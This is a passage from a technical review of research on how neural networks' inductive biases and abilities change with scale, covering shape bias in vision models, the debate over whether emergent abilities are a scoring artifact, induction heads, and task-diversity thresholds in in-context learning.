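where nₛ is the number of pictures a network classifies by shape and nₜ the number it classifies by texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced the test in 2019. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 25 million parameters, chooses texture in 70–80% of such conflicts. People mostly choose shape.

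Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported that their network matched the human preference for shape better than any earlier one. It had over five times as many parameters as the next largest network of its type, but it also differed from ResNet-50 in architecture and training data, so the rise in shape preference can't be attributed to the number of parameters alone. Comparing these two networks also doesn't show whether the rise was gradual.

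Other evidence suggests that adding parameters is not enough to strengthen shape bias. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested systems that use a language model to answer questions about images. Switching to a larger language model raised or lowered shape bias by a few percentage points, and the largest systems did not have the strongest shape bias.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the cue-conflict test is unreliable. A network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape-bias score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. The score can also rise when a network gets worse at recognizing textures but no better at recognizing shapes. The usual test also considers only a small set of answers. When Kim and colleagues allowed all the answers the networks had learned, standard networks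 got 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures right.

People also found the textures hard to identify. Kim and colleagues built a new test from 6,000 clearer images, which show shapes and textures separately. They scored each network by how high it ranked the correct answer, giving 1/2 for second place and 1/100 for hundredth. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one.

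Much of the apparent shift from texture to shape may therefore come from the old test exaggerating the initial preference for texture. The new test also found a consistent shape preference in six large pretrained networks, which the old test had detected less reliably. However, the new test shows shape and texture cues separately, so it measures only how well a network recognizes each one. A network that recognizes both equally well could still favour one when they conflict.

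*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* tests the shape bias measure by removing the conflicting texture from the background. This leaves the object's outline unchanged, so it should hardly affect a true measure of shape preference. But it raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on pictures with altered textures did.

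### Whether scale makes built-in bias matter less

Engineers often build an inductive bias into a network's architecture. A convolutional network checks every part of an image for the same small patterns, which helps because a cat's ear looks much the same wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and has to learn most such regularities from data. Many researchers expect built-in biases to stop being useful with enough scale.

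*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, supports this view. It compares 18 networks pretrained on about 300 million images. Transformers matched the performance of convolutional networks with a quarter to half the compute. Hybrids with a convolutional first stage did slightly better than pure transformers at small compute budgets, but this advantage vanished in larger models.

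*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) notes that the strongest transformers had been trained with far more compute than any convolutional network. Given comparable budgets, convolutional networks performed as well on ImageNet, and their loss followed a smooth scaling law. This undermines the claim that transformers scale better, and is consistent with the choice between the two architectures mattering little in the end.

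Equal accuracy does not prove that two architectures generalize alike. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) compared convolutional networks and transformers more directly by testing them on objects made of line fragments or dots. Line fragments gave convolutional networks an advantage of 10.1% over dots, and transformers an advantage of 7.8%. The difference between these advantages was not significant at the study's 1% level, though it would have been at the more common 5% level.

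In language models, at least one built-in bias fades as training data increases. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) compared ordinary transformers with hybrids in which some layers use forms of attention that need less computation, such as looking back only 128 tokens. After little training, the seven designs differed greatly in their ability to use distant parts of a long text, but the differences shrank with more data. Their loss curves nearly coincided, so neither the differences nor their decline could have been seen from loss alone.

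*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) found a different result in physics. The laws of motion stay the same when a scene is rotated, and an equivariant network has this symmetry built in, so rotating its input rotates its output. The paper compared equivariant and ordinary transformers trained to predict how solid objects move and collide. The equivariant transformer outperformed the ordinary one by a similar factor at every compute budget tested, over a thousandfold range. When data was scarce, training the ordinary transformer on rotated copies of the examples could close the gap, given enough passes through the data.

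Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage can even grow. (This is Khang Ngo, not the Ngo of the takeoff debate.) Their networks predicted the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The loss L fell with compute C as

L = F / C^γ

where F and γ are constants for each architecture. The exponent γ was 0.14 for a network with no built-in symmetry and 0.40 for the one with the most detailed built-in geometry. Ten times as much compute therefore reduced the loss by about 28% in one case and 60% in the other, and the ratio between the two losses grew by a factor of 1.8.

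Rewarding an ordinary network for respecting the symmetry did not improve its exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used networks small enough to fit on one graphics processor, so the gap might stop growing at larger sizes. But the results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that scale makes architecture irrelevant. The contrast with language may arise because the most useful words in a text are usually, but not always, nearby, so more data can correct a network that looks mainly at nearby words. Rotational symmetry holds exactly for every molecule, so more data will never contradict it.

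## Emergent abilities and the effect of how they are scored

The best-known reports of sudden change in language models concern abilities rather than preferences. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Scores stay near chance up to a certain scale, then rise well above chance. The paper collects dozens of examples and loosely calls them phase transitions.

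Many examples of emergent abilities come from few-shot prompting, in which the input contains a few solved problems followed by a new one. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

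Extrapolation can mislead developers. For example, the largest GPT-3 model failed a test of word meaning called Word in Context, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM later passed the test without the changes they had proposed, but only in its 540-billion-parameter version. The next smaller PaLM had 62 billion parameters, so the ability could have appeared anywhere in between, suddenly or gradually. Wei and colleagues stressed that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, since better training data can lower it.

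### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is k tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, its expected score is

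score = pᵏ

For a ten-token answer this gives:

| Probability that a token is right | Expected score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

An improvement from 0.50 to 0.70 removes two of the five errors but raises the score only to 0.03. Small tests can also fail to detect very low scores. On a test of 100 questions, a model with an expected score of 0.001 will get every question wrong about nine times out of ten, so it will seem to have no ability. The formula treats errors as independent, which they aren't, but it reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

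Multiple-choice tests create jumps in another way. A model gets full marks on a question if it gives the right option the highest probability, and no marks otherwise. With two options, a model whose probability for the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no marks to full marks.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with the number of parameters. When they kept the strict score but added many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported there. That share is less striking if most BIG-Bench tests use those methods anyway. More direct evidence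 comes from LaMDA, whose jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when they switched to a continuous score.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" deliberately produced sudden jumps in measured ability by applying a strict pass mark to networks that reconstruct images. Nobody had claimed emergent abilities for large vision models, and Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, attributes this to the less harsh metrics that vision researchers use.

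Rescoring doesn't change a model's outputs, so a jump that disappears under another score gives no reason to think that the larger model learned in a different way. Wei and colleagues had already considered whether scoring could explain the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved while the usual scores were still near chance. They thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answers to get partly right.

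### Changes that survive a continuous score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores rose from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam test, and school mathematics problems in both languages), scores stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2.

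Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam tests. The probability that models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used on LaMDA, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues explain that this is misleading because a model can improve its score just by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers. The score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. A model that gives a wrong option a probability of 100% scores 2, while one that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The models in the experiment did no better than 0.75 until they reached the threshold.

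Du and colleagues found that scores stayed flat until the loss fell below 2.2 and then rose gradually, so the curve bends rather than jumps. A forecaster who extrapolated from the flat part would still miss the rise. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their text and tokenizer.

More recent work hasn't settled how common such cases are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all of them. It cites sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations. Some of this evidence comes from single training runs, so it shows sudden change during training, not as the number of parameters increases. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) has the same limitation. It describes one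 model with 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Statistics of the words the model produced changed abruptly early in training, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual.

### Whether a smooth score helps forecasters

A smooth score is useful only if it measures something people care about. For example, getting nine of the ten digits in an account number right still sends a bank transfer to the wrong account. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue that the measure that matters for many practical and policy questions may itself be all-or-nothing. They add that smooth substitutes can be hard to find, and that MMLU and a test of common sense still showed emergence when they scored them by probability.

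A forecaster also needs the substitute measure before the jump happens. Wei and colleagues noted that the smooth loss they measured did not let them predict the scale at which the ordinary scores would rise sharply. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason for this, based on multiple-choice tests. Suppose that, as a model grows, its probability for the right answer rises from 2% to 4%, while its probability for a tempting wrong answer rises from 1% to 5%. The model is now twice as likely to produce the right answer, but it chooses the wrong one. Predicting the score therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers.

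"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" measured the effect in five families of models. On a test of school science, the log-probability of the right answer tracked training compute closely, with a correlation above 0.75, for about 90% of the questions. When the probability of the right answer was divided by the total probability of all the options, this was true of only about 40%. Using the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability. The three people who wrote the "mirage" paper also worked on this one, so their objection to emergent abilities evidently did not commit them to thinking that abilities are easy to forecast.

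*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a stricter test of the scoring explanation. Researchers would fit a smooth curve only to results from models below the threshold, use it to predict the scale at which the ordinary score rises sharply, and compare that prediction with the actual result. A jump in the continuous score itself would count against the explanation.

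*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews some successes with smooth scores. A method called PassUntil can measure very low success rates, so smaller models can be used to predict a larger model's chance of solving a task. DataDecide compared 25 collections of training text. Continuous scores from models with 0.01% of the target compute made results on five benchmarks more than 80% predictable. But DataDecide was meant to help choose between training datasets, which doesn't require knowing when an ability will first appear.

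### Predicting an ability by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues tried to predict exactly that, using only models that were still at chance. They describe a model's score on a task by

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the ability appears, B is the score before that point, and A is how steeply the score rises afterwards. Fine-tuning a model on the task raises E, which means that the ability appears in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data raises it further. Snell and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters, saved at many points in its pretraining, on different amounts of data. They fitted a curve to the way E moved:

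E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Here D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. Extrapolating the curve to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the loss at which larger models began to succeed. A difference of 0.1 corresponds to about a 10% difference in the typical probability of the correct next token. The method could predict this point 4.3 times ahead in compute on MMLU and 3.9 times ahead on school mathematics, but only about 2 times ahead on the other two tasks. Snell and colleagues contrast this with the thousandfold range over which OpenAI predicted abilities that had already risen above chance. They also predicted that models like Llama 2 would start to solve a set of hard programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, but they had no such model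 to test.

Snell and colleagues count the examples it takes to change a learner's behaviour, much as Turney does to measure a preference. The count fell in a regular way as pretraining continued, even while the ordinary score stayed flat. So on these tasks the models were getting closer to the ability well before any prompt could reveal it. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out something already present in the model or speeds up a change that would have come later.

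### Two groups behind one average

Zhao and colleagues disagree with both sides. In their addition experiments, some networks succeed and others of the same size fail, and averaging their scores hides this split. Suppose successful networks score 90% and unsuccessful ones 5%. If the share of successes rises from 20% to 80%, the average rises from 22% to 73%, although no network scores near either average. Each network's success is then really all-or-nothing, as believers in emergence hold, but the probability of success can change gradually.

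For the addition task, Zhao and colleagues replaced the share of correct answers with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the networks still formed two clusters.

They found the same pattern in real language models. Since training many large models from scratch would cost too much, they took the Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random weights, and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, one group of runs still failed in this way, while another reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs reached that level. A version with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded consistently at 10%. The loss on MMLU answers also fell into clusters,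 but the general training loss varied smoothly from run to run and could not be used to tell which runs had failed.

Performance on a counting task rose steadily with network size for some random seeds and jumped for others, although the data and training settings were identical. Over some ranges of size, average accuracy fell because fewer networks succeeded, even though the successful ones kept improving.

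### Emergence as percolation

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mathematical reason why an ability might appear suddenly as training data grows. Percolation theory studies how scattered links join into one large network, as when enough pores in a rock connect for water to seep through. In the paper's model, the links connect things to their properties.

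A diagram can represent training text by joining an entity, such as "man" or "lawyer", to a property, such as "walks" or "stoic", if the two have occurred together in the text. If the text has called men and lawyers stoic and has described men walking, a path leads from "lawyer" through "stoic" and "man" to "walks". A learner could infer from this path that lawyers walk, even if no sentence mentions it. When there are few lines, the diagram consists of small, separate clusters and allows few such inferences. Beyond a threshold, most new lines join clusters, and one cluster grows to include a large share of the diagram.

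The threshold follows from a short calculation. Let there be E entities and K properties (E no longer stands for a loss), and let each possible line be present with probability p. An entity has pK properties on average, and each property belongs to pE entities. One step across the diagram and back therefore leads to about p²EK entities. A cluster can keep growing only if this number is greater than one, so the threshold is

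p = 1 / √(EK)

About √(EK) of the EK possible lines are present at the threshold. With 100 entities and 400 properties, that is 200 out of 40,000. Quadrupling the number of properties raises it to 400. The threshold marks a phase transition in the strict sense, where the largest cluster's share of the diagram rises from zero without a jump, but with a bend that becomes sharper as the diagram gets larger.

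To test the idea, Lubana and colleagues trained a small transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties in ten classes. The model saw new sentences at every training step, so more steps also meant more data. It learned the grammar within about 100 steps and, at around 1,000, suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. Its accuracy at matching entities with descriptive properties stayed between 10% and 15% for a while, which it could have achieved by memorizing the pairs in the training text. Accuracy later rose to 30–35%, which the model could reach only by inferring pairs it had never seen.

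When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, K, the point at which this climb began moved in proportion to √K, as the theory predicts. The ability to put scrambled descriptive sentences in order also appeared suddenly, but its starting point moved in proportion to K^1.5, which the theory doesn't explain. Four times as many properties would delay the first ability by a factor of two and the second by a factor of eight. The √K result supports the predicted position of the threshold, but it is only indirect evidence that the network makes inferences by following paths of this kind.

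### Which jumps involve a change of bias

A jump in a score is evidence of a shift in inductive bias only if the model also generalizes differently from the same data. Lubana and colleagues' case doesn't meet this condition, because the model had seen more data after the transition than before it. Its inductive bias may have been the same throughout, as in the coin example. The jumps that Zhao and colleagues produced by changing the mixture of training text don't meet the condition either, because the data also differed.

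Most of the examples that Wei and colleagues collected can't settle whether inductive bias shifted with scale. Many developers trained all sizes of a model on the same number of examples, so the data were often comparable. But an arithmetic question has one right answer, and a model that gets it wrong may have learned less from its training text rather than learned a different rule. Du and colleagues' results favour this simpler explanation. If the number of parameters changed how models generalize on these tests, large and small models with the same loss should have scored differently, and they didn't. Test scores are a coarse measure, however, since two models can get the same score by missing different questions. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models with different architectures reached the same pretraining loss but performed differently after fine-tuning.

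One of Wei and colleagues' examples comes close to showing a discontinuous shift in inductive bias. Developers fine-tuned models on tasks phrased as instructions, then tested them on new tasks. The training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at the new tasks and made a 68-billion-parameter model better. The models therefore generalized differently from the same fine-tuning data, which is a difference in bias if pretraining counts as part of a model's bias. But the gap between the sizes is too wide to show whether the change was abrupt, and other researchers soon got the benefit in smaller models of a different design.

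Snell and colleagues' fine-tuned models also hint at such a shift in inductive bias. The weakest models did slightly better than guessing, probably because they had learned which answers were most common. Models beyond the threshold learned something more useful from the same examples. Here too the change was a bend in the performance curve, and its position shifted predictably with the amount of fine-tuning data.

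The clearest cases are two of Zhao and colleagues' experiments. In the question task, six-layer networks applied a single rule far more consistently than three-layer networks trained on the same sentences. This is a difference in bias, but comparing only three and six layers can't show a jump. In the addition task, one-layer networks perfectly added numbers of the lengths they had trained on but failed on longer ones, however wide the networks were. Some deeper networks succeeded on the longer numbers, starting at three layers. This difference in bias is also abrupt, but it comes from very small networks, and nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a large language model to look for the same effect.

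## In-context learning as a new learning process inside the model

In-context learning comes closer to a new learning process than any other change researchers have observed in neural networks. Weight training produces this ability, but the model then learns from its prompt alone, without any change to its weights.

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on many scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset and then froze its weights. When given 99 labelled pictures of clothing, a kind of image absent from its training, the transformer classified the hundredth correctly 62% of the time. A network that learned from 99 such pictures by gradient descent, updating its weights after each one, reached 51%. Weight training had produced a different learning process, one that learned more from the same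 number of examples than gradient descent did.

A model that learns in context has two inductive biases. The bias of weight training determines what kind of in-context learner the model becomes, and the bias of that learner determines what it concludes from a prompt. Either bias could change with scale while the other stays the same.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a prompt consists of the made-up words "blick dax wug blick dax", each a single token, and the model has to predict what comes next. Its weights contain nothing about these words. An induction head can still find the answer, with the help of another attention head in an earlier layer:

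1. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "wug" now carries the information that "dax" came before.
2. At the second "dax", the induction head searches for a position that carries "dax" as its previous token, and finds "wug".
3. The induction head raises the probability that the next token is "wug".

The model has learned from one example that "wug" follows "dax". This small learner is biased towards predicting that whatever followed a token last time will follow it again. Associations learned during training can favour a different answer. In a text about India that has already mentioned New Delhi, those associations may favour "York" after the word "New", while the induction head favours "Delhi". The prediction depends on which contribution is larger.

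Step 2 uses the result of step 1, so a transformer normally needs at least two layers to form an induction head. A single layer can do the same computation only if it is exponentially wider. There is therefore a real threshold in the number of layers, like the one at three layers in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments. But even small language models have more than two layers, so developers passed this threshold long ago.

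### When induction heads form

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues described how induction heads form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that they measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. A model that learns from what it has read should do better on the later token. This advantage grew sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, when induction heads also formed. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

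To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each position received information about the previous token. With this change, one-layer models acquired an in-context ability they otherwise never developed, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is stronger evidence than removing the heads from a trained model, because it shows that making the heads easier to form changes when the ability appears.

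In later controlled experiments that *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites, many heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually, but their contributions added up to a sharp change in the whole network. Other researchers found that a different set of heads contributes most to performance when a prompt contains solved examples of a task. Induction heads, though well understood, therefore probably explain only part of in-context learning.

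Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether one could know in advance when the heads will form. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters and varied the number of text passages per weight update (B) and the number of tokens per passage (C). The number of updates before induction heads start to form was roughly

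U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula puts the change at about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 passages, it puts the change at about 780 updates, or 407 million tokens. The larger batch therefore reaches the change in fewer updates but needs more tokens.

Including model size did not significantly improve the prediction, and the same formula fitted existing models with up to 7 billion parameters. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, although part of that agreement is built in because both numbers include B × C as a factor. Still, this learning process appeared at a predictable point in training in every size tested, which counts against the idea that it appears only at some critical number of parameters.

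Whether training produces induction heads also depends on how often copying from earlier text helps predict the next token. No induction heads formed during a billion tokens of training on passages of 16 tokens or fewer. Aoyama and colleagues then generated artificial text in which they controlled how often a token reappeared in a passage and how reliably the same successor followed it. According to their fitted boundary, if one token in ten is a repeat, the same successor must follow about 37% of the time for induction heads to form. If only one in a hundred is a repeat, the threshold rises to about 89%.

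*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared induction heads with another change in attention, in which many heads become attention sinks that direct most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. The study covered three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. One of them, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, while the other two use all their parameters for every token.

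| Model | Training text | At least three induction heads | Half of all heads are sinks | Rise of sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | The Pile | 6 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens | Gradual |
| OLMo 1B | DCLM | 23 billion tokens | 264 billion tokens | Sharp |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | DCLM | 20 billion tokens or earlier | 419 billion tokens | Gradual |

In the two models trained on DCLM, a collection of web text, induction heads formed 10 to 20 times earlier than attention sinks, measured in training tokens. Pythia's saved versions were too far apart to show whether the two changes began separately. In OLMo, the reorganization of attention visible at around 200 billion tokens was the formation of sinks, which happened long after the model had gained its ability to copy patterns.

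The sinks also show that the same change can be more abrupt in one model than in another. In OLMo, their share of heads rose from 7% to 70% between two successive measurements, while in OLMoE, trained on the same collection of text, it rose gradually. However, OLMo's two measurements were taken at 117 and 264 billion tokens, so even this sharp rise may have taken 100 billion tokens. The evidence on how sharply induction emerges is coarser still. In Pythia, the strongest induction head attended to the right token 4 times as much as to others at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 times as much at 6.3 billion, with no measurement in between.

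Xu also found that the ability persists even as the heads that produce it change. The induction heads present when the ability first appeared and those at the end of training overlapped by only about a third. OLMoE's two strongest early heads stopped copying, but at least one of them switched to detecting repeated tokens, another step in induction. Each model was trained only once, so a second run might have replaced different heads.

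### The task-diversity threshold

An induction head has a simple, fixed bias. To study how an in-context learner's bias depends on training, researchers need a task where they can calculate the predictions that different biases would produce. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) used linear regression. Carroll and colleagues later observed networks moving between a general and a memorized method on the same kind of task.

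Each prompt contained up to 16 examples of inputs x and outputs y, related by y = w·x plus random noise, where the hidden weights w defined the task. The training data contained M different tasks drawn from a normal distribution, and the test used new tasks from the same distribution. If w is always one of the M training tasks, the optimal method is a memorizing one that weights each of those tasks by how well it fits the prompt. If w can be any value from the normal distribution, the optimal method is ridge regression, which is more general.

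A one-dimensional example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose training included only the slopes 1 and −1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. A prompt then shows the points (1, 0.2) and (2, 0.4), which lie on a line with slope 0.2. The memorizing method compares the squared errors of its two candidates, which are 3.2 for slope 1 and 7.2 for slope −1. The odds for slope 1 are

exp((7.2 − 3.2) / (2 × 0.25)) = e⁸ ≈ 3,000 to 1

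so it predicts with a slope of almost exactly 1. Ridge regression estimates the slope as

Σxy / (Σx² + 0.25) = 1.0 / 5.25 ≈ 0.19

Both methods learn from the prompt, and both follow Bayes' rule. They disagree because their priors differ.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers matched the memorizing method, which is the best possible for the training data. They did well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew further, they moved towards ridge regression far more quickly than the memorizing method did. With enough tasks, they solved new ones about as well as possible.

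At a fixed amount of training, this was a smooth crossover. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold between M = 16,384 and M = 32,768 by giving networks more examples of the same tasks. Below the threshold, more examples moved the networks towards memorizing. Above it, more examples moved them towards ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss. If these opposite trends continue indefinitely, the crossover becomes a jump in the limit of infinite data per task, which would make it a phase transition in the strict sense. The experiments support that extrapolation but cannot reach the limit.

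When the number of dimensions rose from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold only roughly doubled each time, even though the volume of possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

A smaller transformer (four layers instead of eight, with narrower internal representations) had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which runs against common expectations. With 8,000 tasks, more data would therefore push the smaller network towards the general method and the larger one towards memorizing. Because the data are the same, this is a difference in the bias of weight training. The threshold may not keep rising with size, since widening the larger network further left it unchanged.

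Crossing the threshold by adding tasks, however, changes the training data, and the bias of weight training may stay constant throughout, as in the coin example. The in-context learner that training produces has a different prior. This is a shift in preference within a learning process that both kinds of network already have.

### From memorizing to learning to learn

Some networks in the experiments of Kirsch and colleagues do not learn from the prompt at all, so the experiments can show in-context learning appearing. The researchers made each task from the digit dataset by applying a random linear transformation to the pixels and shuffling the labels, so a picture of a 3 might belong to class 7. They varied the number of tasks and measured how much accuracy improved from the first picture in a prompt to the last.

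They found three stages:

- With few tasks, the network memorizes them. It classifies the first picture as well as the last and fails on new tasks.
- With more tasks, it uses the examples to identify which training task it is facing. Accuracy rises over the prompt, but only for familiar tasks.
- With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it learns new tasks from the examples, including tasks made from other image datasets.

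In-context learning begins at the second stage. The third stage gives it a broader inductive bias, and this change corresponds to the one from memorizing to ridge regression in the linear task. An ordinary network that sees one picture at a time cannot reach either stage. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size.

Training often seemed stuck before the general learner appeared. In one run, the loss barely moved for around 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Kirsch and colleagues could remove this plateau by giving a fraction of each batch the same label order. The network first memorized that easy pattern and then moved smoothly to general learning. More varied tasks had made the change look sudden, but a small imbalance in the data made it gradual and still produced the same kind of learner. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that natural language contains many such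 easy patterns, which might make the transition smoother in real models.

Parameter count was also a poor predictor of which networks could learn this way. Across several architectures, performance depended much more closely on how much memory a network can use while it reads a prompt. A transformer keeps information about every token in every layer, so its memory grows with prompt length. An LSTM, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size summary, reached 25% on new digit tasks, compared with 74% for the transformer. Forecasters who plot in-context learning against parameter count may therefore be using the wrong variable, since a longer prompt or a different design can enlarge the memory without adding many parameters.

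### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning can disappear after it emerges. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on artificial data where a network can answer correctly either by using the examples in the prompt or by recalling answers stored in its weights. The networks learned in context first, but with further training they came to rely on their weights instead. The training loss kept falling during this shift, so the lost ability was not visible in the loss curve. The same happened across a range of model sizes and datasets.

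Raventós and colleagues saw a similar reversal below their threshold, where networks approached ridge regression early in training and then turned back towards memorizing. Up to 1,024 tasks, the number of steps before networks turned back grew in proportion to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks multiplied it by about 1.9. Networks trained on more tasks kept approaching ridge regression for all 2 million steps, which Raventós and colleagues take as a sign that training follows a different course above the threshold.

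In-context learning can be transient, which limits the comparison with evolution. Rats keep their ability to learn because mazes keep changing, and a rat born with a map of one maze would gain little. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the same items kept returning, so storing them was useful. Almost every document a language model is trained on contains new names and topics, which may be why language models keep their in-context learning, though the experiments used artificial data and cannot confirm this.

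### A trade-off that predicts the switches

These thresholds and reversals look like several separate discontinuities. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues give a single, less dramatic explanation in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They propose that weight training behaves like a Bayesian learner choosing between a memorizing and a general strategy, with a fixed preference for simplicity. The log odds in favour of memorizing are

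η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing strategy's loss is than the other strategy's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two strategies, each estimated as the compressed size of a program that implements the strategy, including any data it needs. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the networks' predictions. The equation resembles the free-energy calculation for a network's solutions, except that evidence grows more slowly than the amount of data.

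Early in training N is small, the complexity term dominates, and the simpler general strategy wins. The evidence for memorizing then accumulates until the odds reverse, which produces transience. More tasks make the memorizing program longer and reduce its advantage in loss, so the reversal comes later. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch, which is proportional to

(complexity term / ΔL)^(1/(1−α))

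If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term while halving ΔL would delay the switch by a factor of 16. A researcher who trains for a fixed time would see memorizing give way to generalizing over a fairly narrow range of task numbers and might report a threshold, even though the formula has no discontinuity, as in the coin example.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on linear regression, on a classification task, and on a game in which a network sees coloured balls from an unknown urn and predicts the next colour. In the urn game, the memorizing strategy is to work out which familiar urn the balls come from, and the general strategy is to count the colours seen so far. Across 72 combinations of task and network settings, the formula closely predicted where the networks fell between the two strategies, with average correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. It also worked for numbers of tasks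 and training steps left out of the fitting. That is a demanding test for a formula with three adjustable constants, although the researchers refitted them for different settings.

The theory conflicts with Raventós and colleagues on whether the threshold is real. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks, which generalized well throughout training, moved closer to both strategies, and approached the memorizing one faster. They conclude that these networks would probably memorize eventually, and that the apparent threshold only reflects how long this would take. But a network may approach both strategies just because it is making fewer errors of every kind, and the two strategies give increasingly similar answers as the number of tasks grows. Raventós and colleagues observed no reversal when they trained four times as long, though one could still occur much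 later. The two accounts predict much the same behaviour for models trained for a realistic time.

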